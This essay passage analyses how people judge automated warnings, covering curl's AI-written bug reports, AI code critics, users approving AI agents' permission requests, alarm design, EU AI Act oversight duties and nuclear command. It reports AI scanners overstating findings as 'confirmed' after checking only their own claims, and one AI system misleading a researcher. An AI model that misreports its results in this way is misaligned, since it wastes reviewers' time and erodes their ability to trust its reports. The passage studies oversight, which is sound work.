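By July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports to curl were "slop", meaning careless AI-generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Protecting billions of devices may have justified that time, but some of the people doing the work had only about three hours a week for curl.

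The curl project tried ways to filter reports that took less work. In May 2025 it began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent slop (Willison, 2025). Brockmeier adds that people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and that anyone curl banned could open a new account. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, when Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 described a real vulnerability.

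### Better tools

When curl introduced the question about AI, Stenberg said the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI's help. It may have received some without knowing, because a report would have looked entirely human if the sender had used AI to find a flaw, checked it and described it in their own words.

The first that he recognised came three months later, on 11 August 2025, from Google's Big Sleep team. In September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with an AI-assisted tool called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that the list led to about 50 fixes. This surprised him because curl's developers already ran several conventional analysers and dealt with everything those tools reported. The rest of the list consisted of a few false alarms and many minor issues that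 the maintainers did not think worth changing. One of the problems found was a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

For several months, curl's maintainers were fixing bugs found with AI while rejecting a flood of AI-written nonsense. They could do both because they still checked what each report claimed. A rule against anything that sounded like AI would have saved them many hours, but it might have led them to reject Rogers's list.

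In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem for curl. He wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, as in the years before the slop. Asked online what curl had done differently, he replied from his account, bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

That was not strictly true, because curl had stopped paying for reports shortly before. This may have driven away people hoping for an easy reward. But Stenberg's early impression in February was that ending the bounty had made little difference, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same improvement. Better tools are therefore the more likely explanation.

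### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

As invented flaws became rarer, the maintainers more often had to decide whether a real one mattered. In May 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team, after several hours' work, accepted one, of low severity. Three of the other four concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

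According to the scan's own notes, the system had rechecked every finding against the source code. That might have removed careless errors, but it was not independent confirmation, because the same system had made the claims. The near-empty list was not good evidence that curl was safe either. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*).

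In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The positive predictive value of these warnings was 11% for vulnerabilities, but 91% for faults of any kind. A maintainer who dismissed them as false alarms would have missed 41 real faults. One who accepted them as written would have prepared 40 unnecessary security announcements and, by following the advice in the completely wrong finding, introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

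A reviewer can reproduce a fault and still not know whether it is a vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI systems find strange combinations of options that cause real misbehaviour but are unlikely to be used by anyone. To recognise these cases, a reviewer needs to know how people use curl, much as a doctor needs to know the patient to judge whether a medically correct drug alert matters.

The maintainers' verdicts are not neutral. They had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly because they were overwhelmed, so 11% is not strictly comparable with earlier rates. Tired reviewers also have an interest in deciding that a flaw doesn't count. But outsiders can check the verdicts. The curl project's disclosure policy commits it to publishing every report it has handled, including those it rejected. Since late October, the project has also assessed less serious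 reports in public, where anyone can object. If curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the international catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and another body can list it.

### How distrust went out of date

In early 2025, signs of AI writing gave a reviewer at curl strong evidence that a report was false, because the project knew of no valid report that had them. Stenberg writes that by late 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. A sign that appears in every report, true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should no longer affect a reviewer's judgement.

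Ignoring such reports also became riskier. In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week, of which 5% were real, so a reviewer who rejected every report would have missed about five vulnerabilities a year. In 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. Some readers still urge Stenberg to "ignore the slop", but he answers that a vulnerability is no less dangerous because AI found it.

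The clearest example came on 15 September 2026, when Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with the company's scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Tong supplied a working demonstration, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. It was the first flaw the curl project had rated high severity since October 2023, and the maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

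The earlier kind of AI slop has not disappeared completely. In August 2026 curl banned a researcher whose AI system had apparently misled him badly, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 August. A reviewer who had switched from distrusting every AI report to believing every one would have wrongly accepted that report and 4 of the 45 findings in November.

By then the maintainers' main difficulty was finding time to deal with correct reports. In late May they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he spent almost all his days on them. If each report took as long to check as in 2025, seven a week would require about 10 to 84 hours of work, not counting fixes. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he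 could not yet say whether attackers had benefited from it. When he described the 45 findings from November, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for attention.

A source that sends mostly trivial warnings may still send an important one, which reviewers could miss if that pressure leads them to drop the source. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider its place in Anthropic's scanning service if the findings remained so minor. Leaving would save time, but the scanner behind those findings had also led to the discovery of the serious flaw in September.

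### Experiments with written criticism

Controlled studies of AI criticism have found a similar mixture of real and invented faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, partly on code in which people had planted bugs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. When the researchers made it search more aggressively, it caught more bugs but also invented more problems, the same trade-off as lowering an alarm's threshold. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

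That result is old for the field, and later models are far better at finding bugs. But the reason for the teams' advantage may still apply, since a person who can read the code can check a criticism against it and reject a false one. Someone who can't read the code can judge the criticism only by the model's argument.

How much people rely on an AI's criticism also depends on what is shown with it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking whether statements were true. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust better matched its accuracy when it displayed only search results and other evidence. This fits the 2026 finding that physicians were much worse at resisting a language model's wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation. A verdict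 with a source attached gives people a reason to stop looking before they have judged the evidence themselves.

For a larger experiment, reported in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about 20,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI system told the reviewers where their own comments seemed vague, mistaken or unprofessional, and 27% of those who received such feedback revised their reviews. As with hospital alerts, this rate does not show how well people judged the warnings, because those who made no changes may have ignored good advice, correctly rejected bad advice or never read it.

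### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out tasks by editing files and running commands, often ask permission before acting. Such a request is a weak warning. It usually appears because the action is a type that could do harm, such as deleting files, and not because anything has detected danger. Approving the request means going ahead despite the warning.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these requests, and described a growing inattention that it called approval fatigue. Such fatigue is plausible, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who refused 7% of requests at random would approve 93% of the harmful ones. A user who refused every harmful request, and a further 6.5% of all requests because they preferred a different approach, would have the same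 overall approval rate.

A user who refused every harmful request and no others would approve 99.5% of requests. Near-automatic approval therefore mainly shows that most requests don't need a decision. Users also get little practice in refusing, and a harmful request will probably arrive after a long run of harmless ones. The laboratory experiments give good reason to expect lapses in those conditions.

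Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped judging each request in advance and started watching the work for signs of trouble. That could be a better use of their attention when a mistake is easy to undo, but it doesn't protect against a command that causes damage before they can interrupt it.

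## Design measures and legal duties that protect justified doubt

An employer who knows only that users approve 93% of an AI agent's requests cannot tell how well those users judge the requests. A hospital that only counts overridden alerts has the same problem. Without a better way to score overrides, nobody can tell whether a new display or rule has helped operators doubt the right warnings.

### Scoring a reviewer's overrides

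Suppose a system raises 1,000 warnings, of which 160 are true. A selective reviewer overrides 700 of them, including 20 true ones. A colleague also overrides 700 but picks them at random.

| | Selective reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 70% | 70% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 97% (680 of 700) | 84% (588 of 700) |
| Share of true warnings lost | 12.5% (20 of 160) | 70% (112 of 160) |
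| Share of false alarms rejected | 81% (680 of 840) | 70% (588 of 840) |

A manager who looked only at the override rate would think the two reviewers equally good. The share of overrides that are correct is not a much better guide. The random reviewer scores 84% only because 84% of the warnings are false. A perfect reviewer would override all 840 false alarms and so have a higher override rate than either of them.

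The selective reviewer prevents 680 needless responses but misses 20 dangers, so it prevents 34 needless responses for each miss. These overrides therefore do more good than obeying every warning only if a miss is less than 34 times as bad as a needless response. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the reviewer is overriding too much, even though 97% of the overrides are correct.

To calculate these figures, someone has to find out what happened after the overrides, and a small sample may not be enough. If an auditor checks 100 of the 700 overrides at random and finds 3 true warnings, the total among all 700 could plausibly be from about 4 to 60. The share of true warnings lost would then be between roughly 3% and 30%, a range too wide to show whether most changes had worked.

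### Independent evidence that arrives in time

A second source of evidence helps only if the operator can consult it before having to respond. Radar data would have reached Petrov too late, but the American officers of 1979 and 1980 could check working sensors within minutes. Strategic Air Command later made that check part of its procedure.

Requiring operators to check a warning against a second source matters because they may ignore evidence that is merely available. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that they knew were accurate, yet they followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. But a compulsory check delays the response to every true warning, and a second sensor costs money to build and maintain. Engineers also need to count how often the two sources fail together.

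Giving operators the original data is usually cheaper than adding a second sensor. It can expose mistakes in the processing, though not in the data themselves. Allegheny's call workers could open the records that the risk tool had misread, and they compensated for many of its errors. The results of the Google DeepMind experiment also supported showing people evidence without a verdict. But reading the data takes time, and some of Manzey's students opened every necessary reading without taking in what it showed.

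Explaining a system's output to operators is a poor substitute for showing them the data. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one of them, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

### Graded alarms

Most of the warnings in this history were yes-or-no signals, which discard information about how far a reading was over the threshold. A graded alarm keeps some of it. Take the sensor from the running example, which raises 590 warnings, and add a higher threshold that only 0.5% of safe readings cross. If the readings follow the usual bell curves, the warnings divide as follows:

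| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 76 | 50 | 60% |
| Weak warning | 19 | 445 | 4% |
| All warnings | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If a miss is five times as bad as a needless response, an operator should act on any warning with more than a 16.7% chance of being true. Acting on the strong warnings and overriding the weak ones then causes about 145 units of harm, compared with 495 for obeying them all and 475 for ignoring them all. But if a miss is 30 times as bad, the threshold drops to 3.2%, and the operator should act on the weak warnings too. Grading warnings as strong or weak helps only when the threshold falls between the two grades' chances of being true.

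Some field evidence suggests that grades can be informative. In the small London police trials, facial recognition matches with higher similarity scores were more often right. But operators may stop reading weak warnings, which in the example include a fifth of the dangers the sensor detects. A grade can also be wrong, as when Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the highest reliability rating.

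*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method in which an AI classifier offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way has made the combined human and AI decisions more accurate. But at 95%, about one set in 20 would lack the right answer, and a person confined to the set could not supply it, even with good reasons for doubt.

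### Removing alerts and repairing them

When staff remove an alert that is nearly always irrelevant, clinicians have more attention for the others, but choosing which alerts to remove is difficult. Masud and colleagues suggested that the Alabama hospital suppress drug allergy alerts for patients who had received the same drug before. In 2023 that would have cut the number of alerts from 101,492 to about 30,100, and the average per patient from 11 to about 3.

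The rule might also remove useful alerts. Doctors accepted only 1,074 alerts that year, and the rule would have removed 718 of them because the patients had received the drug before. That is 67% of the accepted alerts, compared with 70% of all alerts. Perhaps those patients could also have taken the drug safely, but someone should read their charts before the hospital adopts the rule. A more cautious rule would suppress alerts only when the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, and it would still remove about half of the alerts.

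Override logs can help staff find alerts that need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent, a reminder to verify the drugs a patient took before admission, appeared 303,166 times, or about 1,700 times a day, and staff acted on it 1% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the drug list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

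The team used the log to decide where to look, but had to talk to people to learn why staff were overriding alerts. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers pointed to other causes, including the hospital's decision around that time to stop requiring everyone to wear masks. Without the interviews, an analyst might have attributed the rise to carelessness among nurses.

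This work takes a lot of staff time. The Mayo team included a doctor, a nurse and several software specialists, who met every two weeks and consulted a panel of more than 30 experts. Some of the worst alerts were also hard to remove. Eight alerts consistently produced the most overrides, and the panel traced four of them to regulatory requirements.

Removing alerts changes the override rate even if nobody's judgement improves. Staff overrode the 11 most frequent alerts about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. Removing the 11 would therefore lower the overall rate from roughly 84% to 75%. To show that clinicians had become more attentive, the hospital would need to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

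### Planted test cases

In airport security, software can insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the weapon was artificial and records whether the screener noticed it. Screeners get regular practice at spotting weapons, which they might otherwise never see, and managers learn how often each screener misses them.

Planted weapons test whether people notice a danger, so an operator who has to doubt warnings needs planted false alarms instead. In the laboratory, practice with a wrong diagnosis helped people reject a later wrong diagnosis, while practice with unreported faults did not. But the participants knew they were in an experiment. The effect might also fade over months of ordinary work, so an organisation would probably need to keep planting false alarms.

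Planted false alarms can also teach people to doubt too much. London's police probably received about 970 live facial recognition alerts in a year, of which about 10 were wrong. If trainers added 50 false ones, nearly 6% of the alerts officers saw would be wrong instead of 1%. Adding difficult true matches would help, because officers who rejected everything unusual would then fail some tests.

Test cases are dangerous if people can mistake them for real warnings, as happened at NORAD in November 1979. An operator who knows that some warnings are tests may also dismiss a strange but real one as a test. The airport software avoids much of this danger by showing the screener within seconds whether an item was a test. A missile-warning centre would do better to keep its tests on separate equipment.

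### A reversible first step

Sometimes an operator can take a small precaution that keeps the full response available while more evidence arrives. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines, and the physician treating Adam Hart's patient chose a drug that did not add fluid. A stock exchange's trading pause is a similar precaution.

Suppose that in the running example the operator must respond before the second sensor reports, and that a needless full response causes 100 units of harm and a missed danger 500. Obeying all 590 warnings causes 49,500 units of harm, and ignoring them all causes 47,500. Now suppose a precaution that causes one unit of harm keeps the full response possible until the second sensor reports. Taking the precaution every time and responding fully only when both sensors warn causes about 5,600 units of harm, roughly a ninth of either alternative. The operator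 no longer has to choose between obeying and overriding on the evidence of a single warning.

These benefits disappear if the precaution is hard to stop, like the Strategic Air Command's alert of 6 June 1980, or does harm of its own, as China's trading halts may have done. An opponent who sees bombers preparing for take-off may also start preparing, which makes the precaution harder to reverse than it looked. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what evidence will end a precaution and who can order it to stop.

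### Cancellations and system updates

An override protects people only if everyone who might act on the warning learns of the override. In the Kenwood case, the principal reported a possible gun 11 minutes after reviewers had cancelled the alert. A system could send each cancellation to everyone who received the warning, mark the original message as cancelled, and ask those who have authority to act to confirm that they have seen the cancellation.

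The case for systems that relay cancellations rests on a few incidents rather than trials, but they add little burden. The main danger is that a mistaken cancellation would spread as efficiently as a correct one. Each cancellation should therefore include the reason, such as "the object is a crisp packet", so that a person at the scene who can see a gun knows to object.

Operators also need to know when a warning system has changed. Suppose a reviewer has found a cue that is ten times as common in false alarms as in true warnings. When 16% of warnings are true, noticing this cue lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. If an update raises the share of true warnings to 50%, the same cue lowers it only to about 9%. If overriding is justified only below a threshold of 3.2%, an override that was right before the update is now a mistake, even though the reviewer is just as skilled.

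To prevent this, an organisation could give its reviewers a sample of warnings from the new version that are already known to be true or false, and ask which they would override and what share they think are true. Comparing their answers with the facts would show whose trust was out of date. The curl project's experience suggests that this matters, since the share of its reports describing real vulnerabilities roughly tripled in under a year. The organisation would need to collect enough of these known cases before people start using the update. If an AI system changes every few weeks, the test may be obsolete by the time it is ready, and releasing updates less often may work better.

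### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Its rules on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
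- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts safely.

None of this applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced one in July 2026. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems.

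| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems means a hospital or employer could keep using one that was never designed for effective oversight. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

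Article 14's list is sensible but uneven. The power to disregard an output gives an operator formal permission, but not time, evidence or protection from discipline. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Melissa Beebe's experience suggests that this requirement may matter more. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, although the errors in Allegheny were in the inputs.

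The clause on automation bias has some experimental support, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias reduced it. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address the design of systems and the setting in which people use them, which can also cause the bias. For example, a developer could satisfy the clause with a paragraph in the manual even if the employer allows ten seconds for each decision.

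Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Requiring both to agree is better than the arrangement in Romford, where either the control room or the street officers could decide to stop someone. But the two people may look at the same pair of images, so they will probably make some of the same errors. Police and border authorities are also exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the rule may not cover the officers whose mistakes do the most harm.

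### Being answerable without being effective

Green argues that duties of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies and related documents on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others stressed human discretion, and a few required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assumed that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research he reviewed contradicts this. Such policies may reassure the public that a flawed system is safe, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the workers who use it.

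His clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match properly, but they had not chosen the system.

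Green is right about blame, and Petrov's case fits his argument, since Petrov was reprimanded while the satellite's designers escaped criticism. His conclusion that human oversight cannot provide reliable protection is too general. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, but there are others. The Boston pharmacists judged more than four-fifths of overrides appropriate, and curl's maintainers rejected hundreds of false reports. In each case, people could compare the warning with their own knowledge or evidence, which the judges and volunteers in many of Green's studies may have lacked.

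He also argues that officials who trust an algorithm only if people override it often should improve it or stop using it. That makes sense for a tool that recommends prison sentences, but less for a warning about a rare danger, where even a good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. But Green usefully objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. A reviewer could satisfy such guidance by disagreeing at random, as the scoring example shows.

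Green wants institutions to be responsible for overseeing algorithms, and to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. These requirements would prevent an organisation from buying a poor system and then appointing someone to take the blame. They would also delay good systems, and a test before adoption may be a poor guide to how staff will behave after a year of mostly correct advice.

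Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a particular person could have prevented the harm. They propose that someone oversees a system effectively only if that person has all of the following:

- *causal power*, meaning that their actions can change what the system does or what results from it;
- *epistemic access*, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
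- *self-control*, meaning that they can choose an action and carry it out, without being too tired or bored to pay attention;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and have no conflicting aim.

On this account, a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible. Someone who lacks any one of them is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, whatever the organisation's rules say. The first officer of Lion Air 610 knew too little about MCAS to oversee it effectively. The principal at Kenwood had the power to prevent the police response but did not know about the cancellation. A worker who believes a warning is false but fears a written complaint has both power and knowledge, but may still intend mainly to avoid trouble. Sterz and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that people who must file a report after each override may stop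 overriding if they think they could not explain themselves well.

These conditions help an investigator find what was missing, but they don't measure performance. A reviewer could have power, good information, full attention and good intentions, and still override too many true warnings. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add a test of performance, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Applying that test requires the kind of follow-up used in the scoring example.

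Gaube and colleagues would also divide oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, a system designer might watch for falling accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained. The radiologist then doesn't have to discover alone that an update has made the system worse. But each person may assume someone else is checking, so the organisation has to assign the tasks explicitly. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to do so.

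### Human control of nuclear weapons

The same problem arises in promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It calls for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. When a committee of the Assembly voted on the draft, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

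A country can oppose the resolution without wanting AI to launch missiles. The United States voted against it, although Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international rules on AI. When the United States opposed another resolution on military AI, its delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology".

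*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first exchange on military AI under UN auspices. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has such weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

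Even a binding promise that a human will make the final decision could offer little protection against a false alarm. Suppose software combines all the satellite and radar data, concludes that 200 missiles are approaching, draws them on a map, writes a summary and estimates the probability of an attack at 97%. The map, the summary and the estimate will agree even if the software is wrong, because they all come from the same analysis. Telephoning another command post won't help if its officers are looking at the same assessment. A president who then orders retaliation has made a human decision, but without seeing anything that could have exposed the error.

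In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that president has causal power but not epistemic access. The officers of June 1980 were better placed because they could compare the false numbers with sensor data that had not passed through the faulty device. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be giving officers at least one source of sensor data that bypasses the AI system and training them to read it.

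Keeping AI out of the analysis would not guarantee independent evidence. Officers have depended on computers to process sensor data since the 1960s, and the Soviet program that mistook sunlight for missiles was not AI in the modern sense. A better system might have recognised the reflection. The UN resolution is useful because it covers the systems that carry information to decision makers, while the promise by Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use the weapons.

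Officers also need time to use independent evidence. Speakers at a forum warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to consider their options (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Faster analysis could instead give them more time, since the missiles would take just as long to arrive, but only if commanders use the extra minutes to check the warning rather than to respond sooner.
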